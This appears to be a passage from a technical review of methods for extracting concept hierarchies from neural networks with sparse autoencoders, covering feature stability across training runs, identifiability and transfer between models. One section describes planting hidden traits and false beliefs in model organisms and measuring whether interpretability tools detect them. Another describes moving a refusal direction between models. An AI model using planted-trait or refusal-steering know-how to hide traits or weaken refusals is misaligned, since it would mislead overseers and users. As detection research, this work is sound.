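Steering scores are weak evidence of where a concept belongs in a hierarchy. A response about owls is also about birds, so a feature for owls could score well as a feature for birds. The test would also have to check whether the response favours one kind of bird over others. Park and colleagues similarly measured whether adding an *animal* vector favoured mammals over reptiles.

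### What observation and intervention can establish

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability researchers often make stronger claims than their evidence supports. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of question. Associational questions concern what occurs together, interventional questions concern what happens on average when someone changes something, and counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in one particular case.

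Activation coverage measures only how features in a hierarchy are associated. If *bird* is active on 95 per cent of the inputs that activate *owl*, *bird* usually accompanies *owl* in that dataset, but the network may not use *bird* to identify owls. If switching off *bird* changes the model's answers, the feature affects those answers on the tested prompts. But another part of the network might have the same effect, and the result might not hold for other prompts.

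Steering has similar limits. Joshi and colleagues point out that a direction that reliably controls behaviour may still mix several concepts or work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Calling it the model's own concept requires further evidence, for example that it works on different kinds of data and doesn't change other behaviour.

A review of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers found that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. That count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some authors use loosely, so it measures ambiguity as much as error.

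The boundary between interventional and counterfactual questions is less strict for neural networks than in medicine, because a researcher can run the same photograph through a network again with one activation changed, while a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. The harder problems are deciding what to hold constant and knowing whether the result applies to other photographs.

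Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, are more pragmatic and judge methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. On this view, a hierarchy that lets someone remove all birds from a model's output is good enough, whatever the network does internally. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task doesn't reliably predict success on the next unless researchers know why the method worked. They cite probes built on SAE features that failed when the data changed. The disagreement matters most for uses where nobody can test every case in advance.

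Joshi and colleagues also explain why observation alone may never settle which features are right. Observation can't separate two concepts that always change together, and in a hierarchy the child never occurs without its parent. In the dog example, where other animals give the vector $a$ and dogs give $a + r$, a dictionary with separate features and one with absorption reconstruct the data equally well. An intervention that adds $r$ without $a$ could separate the two, but it gives the network a dog that is not an animal. No real input produces such a vector, so the network's response to it may be poor evidence of how it handles real dogs.

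## Whether repeated extraction gives the same ontology

If several dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well, training may produce any of them. Researchers can test this by repeating the extraction with a different random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights, or with a different dictionary size. The network stays the same, so any change in the ontology comes from the extraction method.

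### When the data allow only one answer

Concepts are identifiable if unlimited data, together with the method's assumptions, leave only one possible set of them. This can fail even in a tiny case. Suppose half of all photographs show owls and have the vector $(1, 1)$, while the other half show other birds and have the vector $(1, -1)$. Three dictionaries reconstruct every photograph exactly:

| Dictionary | Active on owls | Active on other birds | Active features per photograph |
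|---|---|---|---|
| A: *bird* along (1, −1), *owl* along (0, 1) | *bird*, *owl* | *bird* | 1.5 |
| B: *bird* along (1, 1), *non-owl* along (0, −1) | *bird* | *bird*, *non-owl* | 1.5 |
| C: *owl* along (1, 1), *non-owl* along (1, −1) | *owl* | *non-owl* | 1 |

A and B are mirror images, so no measure of error or sparsity can distinguish them, but the child of *bird* is *owl* in A and every bird except the owl in B. C has no general feature for birds, but SAE training would favour it because it is sparser than both A and B.

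Squires and Ravikumar give a general method for deciding when such ambiguity disappears. They treat concepts as hidden causes of the activations. A model consists of a distribution $Q$ that describes how often and how strongly concepts occur, and a possibly random rule $K$ that turns concepts into activations. In one of their examples, two observations $u$ and $v$ are equally common. In the first model, one concept occurs three quarters of the time and produces $u$ in two thirds of those cases and $v$ in the rest, while a rarer concept always produces $v$. In the second model, each observation has its own concept. Both models predict the same data, but observing $v$ leaves the concept uncertain only in the first.

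Their main result concerns re-encodings, which are one-to-one ways of replacing the concepts with new ones. The concepts are identifiable if

$$\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{Q}) \cap \mathcal{T}(\mathcal{K}) \subseteq G.$$

$\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{Q})$ contains the re-encodings whose new concepts still satisfy the assumptions about how concepts occur. $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{K})$ contains those for which some permitted rule still produces the same activations. $G$ contains the harmless changes, such as listing the concepts in another order. If only harmless changes belong to both $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{Q})$ and $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{K})$, the answer is unique except for those changes.

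Independent component analysis, an older statistical method, shows how assumptions narrow the set of concepts that could explain the same activations. If we assume only that activations are a linear function of the concepts, any invertible linear transformation of the concepts is also possible. Requiring the concepts to be independent and have the same variance can still leave every rotation and reflection possible. Also assuming that at most one concept is normally distributed leaves only changes of order and sign.

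For dictionaries such as those of SAEs, the assumptions are that at most $s$ concepts are active at once and that each vector is a weighted sum of their directions. Squires and Ravikumar use their theorem to recover a classic guarantee based on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds $2s$, two different sets of activations cannot produce the same vector, because subtracting one sum from the other would show that at most $2s$ directions are linearly dependent. A longer argument shows that the dictionary itself is then unique, apart from the order and scale of its features.

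However, this guarantee assumes that every combination of up to $s$ concepts can occur, including each concept alone. A hierarchy violates this assumption because some concepts imply others. For example, "owl" never occurs without "bird". The guarantee therefore does not cover data with the hierarchical relations that an ontology is meant to describe.

Ordinary SAEs don't enforce the spark condition either. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it after training. Computing the spark exactly is impractical for large dictionaries, but it is at least $1 + 1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the largest cosine between any two directions, ignoring sign. For 32 active features, this bound would guarantee uniqueness only if $\mu$ were below about 0.016. Even random directions in 768 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.036, so almost any real dictionary would fail this check, though failing wouldn't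 show that the spark condition is violated. The theorem also assumes that the model fits the data exactly, and it doesn't address whether training finds the best dictionary.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough SAE would find one definitive list of features. Such a list would have to be unique and complete, and its features could not be divided further.

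"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by moving features from larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) into smaller ones, using eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 features. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already covers that information and now counts it twice, so the researchers swap the overlapping features instead. Trying every combination would take too long, so they treat a feature as new if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller SAE is below 0.7.

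By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary were new compared with the dictionary half its size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. A concept missing from a small dictionary may therefore still be present in the network.

Larger dictionaries can also lose general concepts. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, because activating a single *blue square* feature is sparser than activating both *blue* and *square*. Both dictionaries describe the same content, but the larger one has no *blue* or *square* feature to serve as a parent concept.

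To see whether features could be divided further, researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 features in an earlier one. This "meta-SAE" rebuilds each direction from four parts on average, chosen from 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein divided into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

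Some of these parts look like parent concepts, since Einstein was a scientist, but others do not. The feature for the Android operating system had a part for Californian cities, which reflects an association rather than an is-a relation. The parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. Still, they closely resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features, trained directly on the network. Two methods thus produced similar coarse features, which is some evidence that the upper levels of an ontology depend less on the method.

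### Dictionaries that differ only in the seed

Unlike a change of size, a change of seed leaves the SAE's task the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, with different initial weights. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one, maximizing total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

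In Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared 30 per cent. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Many features that the two SAEs did not share were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. An ontology built from one run can therefore omit concepts that another run would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features usefully divide up the activations but are not a complete list of what the model uses.

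Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They measure consistency by finding the best one-to-one pairing between the directions in two learned dictionaries and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. SynthSAEBench uses the same score to compare a learned dictionary with the true one. On generated data with 16 true directions in eight dimensions, SAEs that keep only the $k$ strongest features (TopK SAEs) recovered the true directions with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard design. On Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs reached a consistency of about 0.80.

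An average can combine near-perfect matches with poor ones, so this does not mean that 80 per cent of the features recur. The studies also differ in other ways. For the largest comparison, which the table includes, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026).

| Study | Network | Features | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
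| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | share with encoder and decoder matches | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | share with encoder and decoder matches | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 16,384 | average decoder cosine | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | average chance of a decoder match in another run | about 75% |

Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Their result shows that researchers can achieve higher consistency than the lowest reported figures, but much of the apparent gap comes from a different measure and a smaller dictionary.

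### Which features recur

Common features recur more reliably than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' Pythia experiment, the average cosine similarity between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent. General concepts apply to more inputs than the more specific concepts below them, so the top of an extracted hierarchy should be more reproducible than the bottom.

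A dictionary of the wrong size also causes disagreement between runs. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 features for 80 true directions, the SAEs scored 0.95 for recovering the true directions but only 0.77 for agreement with each other. The spare features allowed several good matches for the same direction, and each run kept a different selection. With 80 features for 800 directions, the scores were 0.75 for recovery and 0.60 for agreement.

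Gerasimov and colleagues found that 52 per cent of features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent recurred in no more than 5 per cent of them. Longer training reduced this unstable group, but about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Most unstable features responded to spelling or punctuation, and removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions.

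The individual features changed between runs, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Their SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but features for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The SAEs consistently found the plane but divided it into features differently from run to run. Circular concepts, such as the days of the week, could cause the same problem.

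Researchers disagree about which SAE design is most consistent. Song and colleagues rank TopK first and attribute the standard design's lower score to its many rarely active features. Paulo and Belrose find the standard design more stable, as do Gerasimov and colleagues. In the GPT-2 experiments, under 1 per cent of the standard design's features were unstable, but the design explained only 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK at similar sparsity.

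There is more agreement that allowing more active features makes TopK SAEs less stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* reports that about 64 per cent of features were stable with 64 active at once, 56 per cent with 128 and almost none with 256. The proposal to relax sparsity so that parents and children activate together might therefore improve the hierarchy's behaviour within one run but make it harder to reproduce in the next.

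### Stable totals and stable links

Hierarchies from different runs can have the same size and shape but contain different relations. Grandien and colleagues found that the numbers of features, links and levels varied little over three seeds. This shows only that the totals are stable, which isn't enough to support their conclusion that the learned structures do not depend much on training. For example, one graph could link *bird* to *owl* and another *vehicle* to *lorry*, and both would have two features and one link. The H-SAE's design fixes its number of links, so that number was the same in every run even though most of its child features were meaningless.

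Researchers appear not to have measured how many individual is-a links recur across seeds. A link can recur only if both of its features do. If each feature had a 75 per cent chance of reappearing, independently of the other, both would reappear for 56 per cent of links, or 18 per cent if the chance were 42 per cent. Links between common features should recur more often than this, but some links will disappear even when both features recur. For example, if a link requires coverage of at least 0.9, a fall from 0.91 to 0.89 removes it.

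The closest evidence concerns attribution graphs, which show how strongly features influence each other and the output. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin (2026)* compares these graphs across runs with different seeds. Matching features one to one reproduced the other run's graph with a score of 0.22, where 1 would be perfect. Expressing each feature as a combination of several features from the other run raised the score to 0.57. The combinations scored 0.85 when the comparison covered only the features one run had selected for its graph, but 0.47 when the other run's graph was also limited to the features it had selected. The features behind that drop lay just below the cut-off for inclusion. Is-a graphs may behave differently, but they also use cut-offs. Publishing the coverage of every possible link would therefore allow a fairer comparison than listing only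 the links that passed.

Researchers could measure the stability of is-a links directly by running two SAEs on the same images, matching their features, and counting the links that appear in both graphs. They would also need to repeat the count with shuffled links, since a few parents with many children could produce some agreement by chance.

### Could several ontologies be correct?

Some disagreement between ontologies is harmless. A shop might list a piano under furniture and a music school might list it under instruments, and both would be right. Leask and colleagues likewise recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. For example, removing all birds from a model's output requires a general feature, but someone studying owls needs narrower ones.

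This defence works for dictionary size, which a researcher can choose for a reason. It is weaker for the random seed, because researchers don't choose a seed for the concepts it produces. It could still hold if different runs merely expressed the same information in different ways, as the stable regions found by Gerasimov and colleagues suggest for some features.

But equivalent descriptions can have different effects in use. In the example with owls, dictionaries A and B both reconstruct every photograph. Switching off the child in A turns the vector for an owl, $(1, 1)$, into the vector for another bird, $(1, -1)$, while switching off the child in B turns the vector for another bird into the vector for an owl. A researcher who wants to remove owls therefore needs A, but has to test the intervention to find out which dictionary training has produced.

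An ontology's usefulness is not enough to support a claim about the network itself. If *owl* falls under *bird* in one run and under *night* in the next, neither run alone shows how the network organises owls. Both links may be real associations, in which case the ontology should include both. Song and colleagues accept that single runs are useful for exploration, but argue that claims about causes or safety require measurements showing that the ontology is stable across runs.

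Stability can also come from the extraction method rather than the network. Clustering the same class averages always gives the same tree, and a training loss that rewards absorption may hide the same parent concept in every run. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, so most of the stability in the trained model depends on what it learned. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features could still score well.

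Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained few unstable features. An ontology built on such a dictionary should be easier to reproduce, but this method would also select features that have the same flaw in every run, such as a *bird* feature that always misses owls.

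## Whether results from controlled settings hold in large models

Tests with known answers use generated vectors or small networks, but the models people most want to understand are large and trained on open-ended data. A method that works on generated vectors may not work on a trained network, and what researchers find in a small network may change as networks grow. Even a hierarchy extracted correctly from one large model may be missing from another.

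### From generated vectors to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five patterns that appear both on SynthSAEBench, their set of generated vectors with a built-in hierarchy, and in SAEs trained on language models. They conclude that results on the benchmark carry over to real models.

| Pattern on SynthSAEBench | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs recover concepts best but reconstruct poorly | In Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues measured far less absorption than in a flat SAE, but slightly worse reconstruction |
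| Matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct best but recover concepts poorly | In GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues found the best reconstructions but more absorption than in a flat SAE |
| Probes detect concepts better than SAE features do | In Gemma-2-9B, ordinary probes did better on average over 113 tasks |
| Allowing more active features raises recall and lowers precision | In Gemma-2-2B, first-letter features in denser SAEs caught more words but were wrong more often |
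| BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform almost identically | Earlier papers rank both among the best designs |

The evidence on probes is the most extensive. It also shows why the same pattern can have different causes in generated and real data.

### Probes and SAE features on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each question, they trained classifiers on activations from Gemma-2-9B, then repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Five ordinary methods, including a linear probe, used the activation vectors directly. The SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

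If SAE features correspond to concepts, they should help most when the training data are poor, because the classifier only has to pick out the right concept. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also trained classifiers on as few as two examples, on very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels, and on data with wrong labels, and they tested classifiers on texts unlike the training texts.

Because some SAE probes will win by luck if enough SAEs are tried, the researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each task, once from the ordinary methods alone and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes did not help on average with scarce or unbalanced data either. For wrong labels and unfamiliar texts, where validation data are unreliable, they compared an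 SAE probe directly with a linear probe. The SAE probe was no better with wrong labels and often worse on unfamiliar texts.

One failure matters for ontologies because a feature's description was broader than the concept it detected. The feature, described as detecting mentions of living rooms, identified English sentences containing "living room" with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. On the same sentences in French, the score fell to 0.64, and the feature did not activate on the French phrase at all. A more accurate label is therefore "the English phrase *living room*". SynthSAEBench has no equivalent of a change of language, because each concept has the same direction in every sample. SAEs do worse than probes on both SynthSAEBench and Gemma, but the synthetic data lacks at least part of what causes the gap in Gemma.

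SAE features did help in one case. Many sentences in a standard grammar dataset are mislabeled, according to a majority vote of three language models. On these sentences, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text matched the vote much more often than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels did. An SAE learns its features without labels, which may protect them from labeling errors.

Earlier work at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes. That work used each feature's highest activation over the whole text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues mainly used the last token. When they used the whole text on 60 of their datasets, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to use. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also says that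 the choice of baseline matters here, but that it should not be used to explain every disagreement between studies, which also differ in their features, classifiers and ways of combining tokens.

The results also weaken the case that SynthSAEBench's ranking of designs carries over to real data. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, including the Matryoshka design. Newer types did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that its new SAEs beat the available alternatives on the probing tasks in SAEBench but improved only marginally on the 113 tasks. If a ranking does not fully carry over from one set of real tasks to another, close agreement between rankings on generated and real data would be surprising.

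The two comparisons with probes also measure different things. SynthSAEBench tests single features on concepts that certainly exist in the data. The 113 tasks allow up to 128 features, but people chose the questions, and a model may have no single concept for "appeared on a front page".

### What the shared patterns can establish

Results on generated data and in large models agree on which design does better and how scores change with sparsity. The scores themselves do not carry over, so the best SAE's F1 on generated data does not predict how accurately features detect concepts in Gemma. The five patterns also do not cover links between concepts. The Matryoshka design recovers individual concepts best on SynthSAEBench, yet most of its links failed in Shen and colleagues' comparison on Gemma-2-2B.

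Most of the patterns were known before the benchmark existed. Reproducing them shows that the generated data are not obviously unrealistic, but data with the wrong structure could produce the same patterns. Correctly predicting something nobody had measured would be stronger evidence.

The benchmark's explanation for the failure of matching pursuit, that the algorithm fits accidental overlaps between directions, offers such a prediction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate how these overlaps depend on size. If $N$ concepts have random directions in $D$ dimensions, the average overlap between a concept and its nearest neighbour is roughly proportional to

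$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{D}}.$$

Raising the number of concepts from ten million to a billion increases the average overlap by only 13 per cent, while doubling the number of dimensions reduces it by 29 per cent. With 6,000 dimensions, even ten trillion concepts would have an average overlap below 0.1, compared with 0.15 on SynthSAEBench. If the explanation is right, matching pursuit should recover concepts better in wide networks than in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions. Researchers could test this by training the same design on networks of different widths.

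The formula also shows that the unknown number of concepts in a language model matters little if their directions are random. The directions of related concepts probably aren't random, which matters more. SynthSAEBench refines *animal* into *dog* and *wolf* in unrelated directions, but a real network may use similar ones. Matching pursuit struggled with very similar sibling concepts in Costa and colleagues' small tests, and no one has established how similar siblings are in a language model. The benchmark also allows only one child of each parent to be active at a time, but a sentence can mention both an owl and a mouse.

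Agreement with tests on real models is also less informative because some of these tests barely distinguish learned directions from random ones, so they cannot confirm a fine ranking of SAE designs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with ones in which the encoder or decoder keeps its random starting values. On probing with five features, these partly random SAEs scored only 3 to 8 per cent lower. Another version, whose decoder directions could change only slightly from their random start, matched and sometimes beat fully trained standard SAEs at preserving the language model's predictions.

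Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the main problem lies in how SAEs are built and trained rather than in the assumption that concepts are directions. But both problems could occur in a real network. Some concepts may not be single directions, and an SAE might miss some concepts even if all of them were. They accept that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. They propose a comparison that would test the assumption about directions. It involves generating data under different assumptions, for example with concepts that lie on curved surfaces, and comparing how SAEs train on each kind of data with how they train on language models.

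### One method on small and large networks

Comparing trained networks of different sizes avoids the need to invent data, but few studies apply exactly the same method to both small and large networks. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) applies a method called DISCOVER to networks that reverse lists of letters and to language models with up to 27 billion parameters. DISCOVER tests whether a vector records which element occupies which position, which is a different kind of structure from an is-a hierarchy.

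Adding up concept vectors cannot do this, because "the owl chased the mouse" and "the mouse chased the owl" contain the same words. The proposed solution gives each element, or filler, a vector $f$ and each position, or role, a vector $r$. The formula for the whole is

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. $W$ and $b$ turn the result into a vector of the network's size.

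Suppose that *owl* is $(1, 0)$, *mouse* is $(0, 1)$, *subject* is $(1, 0)$ and *object* is $(0, 1)$. Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, the sums are:

| Sentence | Words added | Words combined with roles |
|---|---|---|
| the owl chased the mouse | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| the mouse chased the owl | (1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

This arrangement would make an ontology harder to extract. The owl contributes $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ as the subject and $(0, 1, 0, 0)$ as the object, and these directions are at right angles. An SAE trained on such vectors could learn two features for owls, and a researcher would have to recognise them as one concept.

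DISCOVER needs proposed roles, such as "first", "second" and "third". It then learns the vectors, $W$ and $b$ so that the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors. It replaces the network's vectors with this output and checks whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer. This is a stricter test than checking which features are active together, because the network has to work with the proposed structure.

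In ten small recurrent networks trained to reverse lists, the best roles combined a letter's position from the left with its position from the right. After the replacement, every network still produced the correct list at least 99.98 per cent of the time. McCoy and colleagues then trained four types of network to copy, reverse or interleave lists. The same roles gave an average accuracy of at least 97 per cent in all 12 combinations of network type and task. Treating a list as an unordered collection failed on these tasks but worked for networks trained to sort letters, a task where the original order doesn't matter.

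DISCOVER was used to approximate the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence in seven language models. A separate network could recover the preceding words from both the original vector and the approximation. For sentences with varied grammar, roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on the grammatical tree, a structure that linguists find natural but that described these vectors poorly.

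The fullest test replaced the vectors for almost all the input in GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. Average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task, so the general formula held in a larger model. But the roles that worked best were specific to each task, such as "adjective describing the object". Each token's vector also had to include information about earlier tokens, whereas one letter per vector had been enough in the small transformers.

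Changing one part of the formula usually had the intended effect. For example, when the researchers moved "polite" from the object to the subject, GPT-OSS-20b responded as if it had read "the polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of change, the model gave the intended response 90 per cent of the time on average. Changing a word's identity mostly required editing its own vector, but changing its position also required edits to other tokens.

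These results make it more plausible that methods developed on small networks can work on large ones. They do not show that an unsupervised method would find the structure, because the researchers supplied the roles. The roles can also fit well while making distinctions that the network does not. For example, roles that specify position from both ends will always fit a network that encodes only position from the left, because they include that position. Similarly, an overly detailed hierarchy could fit a network that represents only its upper levels.

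### Differences between small networks

Findings from one small network may not hold even for other networks of the same size. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other, a hierarchical rule, also required correct nesting. For example, the string ")(" satisfies only the first rule.

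All the networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar kinds of string, but they followed different rules on new ones. One-layer networks never learned nesting, and two-layer networks learned it more often than three-layer ones. The random starting values also affected which rule a network learned. A hierarchical solution in one network is therefore weak evidence that a larger network will use it, even if both are trained on the same data.

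### Planted traits as a test

Researchers can also obtain known answers by further training a real language model to have a chosen trait. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with the animals that biologists study. It is as complex as a real model, but the extra training may store the trait in an unusually obvious way.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 models of about a billion parameters each. They used several methods to train each of three traits into the models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models trained by different methods showed a given trait about equally often, and measured how well four interpretability methods detected the traits.

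The training method had a large effect on how easily a trait could be found. Traits added during the model's original preference training were usually among the hardest to find, while traits added afterwards were often easier. Other models learned a trait only by imitating the answers of a model that had it. A method that uses a language model to describe activations identified the trait in 16 per cent of cases in these models, compared with 41 per cent in directly trained models. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the differences.

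A benchmark for ontologies could use the same approach, for example by teaching a language model an invented hierarchy of *bleggs* and *lants*. If an SAE then recovered the link between the two, the result might depend on how the researchers taught the hierarchy. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing several training methods and base models, matching how strongly the models show the trait, and including imitators as hard cases. For a hierarchy, matching would mean that all versions of the model answer questions about bleggs and lants equally well. Their study used only small models and harmless traits, and SAEs gave too little signal for its main results, so it is unclear how much the training method would affect a hierarchy found with SAEs.

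### Carrying concept directions between large models

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested whether concepts found in one language model also apply to others. They used 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as a source for the other ten, which gives 110 pairs.

For each pair, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and learned a linear map from the source's activation vectors to the target's. They then took a direction found in the source, sent it through the map and used it in the target. One direction makes a model refuse requests, a second helps it choose correct answers, and a third detects whether a review is positive. The main score compares the carried direction with the target's own:

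$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{own}} - E_0}.$$

$E_0$ is the result when no direction is applied. If the target's own direction raises refusals from 0 to 80 per cent and the carried direction raises them to 40 per cent, the score is 50 per cent.

The outcome depended mainly on the prompts used to learn the map. ARC and TruthfulQA are two sets of questions with known answers.

| Prompts used to learn the map | Refusal | Correct answers, ARC | Correct answers, TruthfulQA |
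|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| Ordinary questions from nine fields | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts like those in the task | 102% | 88% | 98% |

Random directions recovered at most 1 per cent of the effect on refusal. Thirty-two additional prompts were enough to make the refusal direction work fully. Differences in model size mattered little. A direction from a model with 1 billion parameters worked as well in a model with 70 billion as the larger model's own direction did.

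Armstrong and colleagues explain the role of the prompts with a measure of coverage, which is separate from activation coverage. A map can learn only about directions along which its training prompts vary. In the earlier example, *dog* has the vector $a + r$. If the prompts vary along the *animal* direction $a$ but never along the refinement $r$, the map carries *dog* over as if it were *animal*, and the distinction between dogs and other animals is lost. Only $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71 per cent, of the vector's length lies along the direction for which the map has data.

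Carrying over a whole ontology would therefore require prompts that cover all its distinctions, including the rare ones near the bottom. With such prompts, a linear map $M$ would preserve the sum of parent and refinement, because

$$M(a + r) = Ma + Mr.$$

The transfer does not necessarily preserve the right angle between them, so a parent-child pair could carry over to the new model and still fail Park and colleagues' geometric test there.

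Armstrong and colleagues tested single directions rather than parent-child pairs. Their results show that large models can encode a concept in corresponding ways, which fits Hu and colleagues' finding that relations between words are similar across model families. These results do not show that two extractions would produce the same ontology, since separate SAEs can learn different features even from the same model.

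### What it means for a link to generalise

Two models could share a hierarchy in several senses. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes five ways parts of different models can correspond. The table applies each one to the link between *bird* and *owl*.

| Kind of correspondence | Question about the link |
|---|---|
| Functional | Do both models have features that detect birds and owls? |
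| Developmental | Do these features appear at similar points in training? |
| Positional | Are they at similar depths in the network? |
| Relational | Is *bird* active when *owl* is active in both models? |
| Configurational | Do the two directions form a similar geometric pattern? |

A finding can generalise in some respects but not others. Trott studied attention heads, parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens, in four Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters. He followed nine training runs of each model and looked for heads that focus on the previous token. These heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens of training in all four sizes, somewhat earlier in the larger models. Their position in the network varied much more, both between runs and between sizes.

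Claims about hierarchies should be just as specific. Grandien and colleagues found that SAE designs ranked similarly on three encoders. This showed that the designs' strengths and weaknesses generalise, but not whether the encoders share a particular link, such as the one between *bird* and *owl*.

### The size of the models tested so far

The table lists the largest models on which the groups named in the last column tested the main methods.

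| Method | Largest model | Parameters | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling neurons with WordNet terms (HINT) | VGG-19 | 0.14 billion | Wang and colleagues |
| Clustering class averages | CLIP, SigLIP and similar models | mostly under 1 billion | Schwalbe and colleagues |
| Feature families from a flat SAE | an OpenAI embedding model | undisclosed | O'Neill and colleagues |
| Activation-coverage graph from a flat SAE | Gemma-2-2B | 2.6 billion | Shen and colleagues |
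| Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries | Gemma-2-2B | 2.6 billion | Bussmann and colleagues |
| H-SAE | Gemma-2-2B | 2.6 billion | Muchane and colleagues |
| HSAE | Gemma-2-2B | 2.6 billion | Luo and colleagues |
| Tree SAE and Adaptive Graph SAE | Gemma-2-2B | 2.6 billion | Shen and colleagues |
| Parent-plus-refinement test on word vectors | LLaMA-3-8B | 8 billion | Park and colleagues |

The evidence for hierarchical SAEs in language models comes largely from one model, Gemma-2-2B. Grandien and colleagues also tested several of the SAE designs on Gemma-4 E2B, another small model.

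Public SAEs already exist for larger models. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs with up to a million features for Gemma-2-9B, and others for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers could build activation-coverage graphs for these models without training anything new. Comparing them with a graph for Gemma-2-2B would directly test whether the hierarchy changes with model size.

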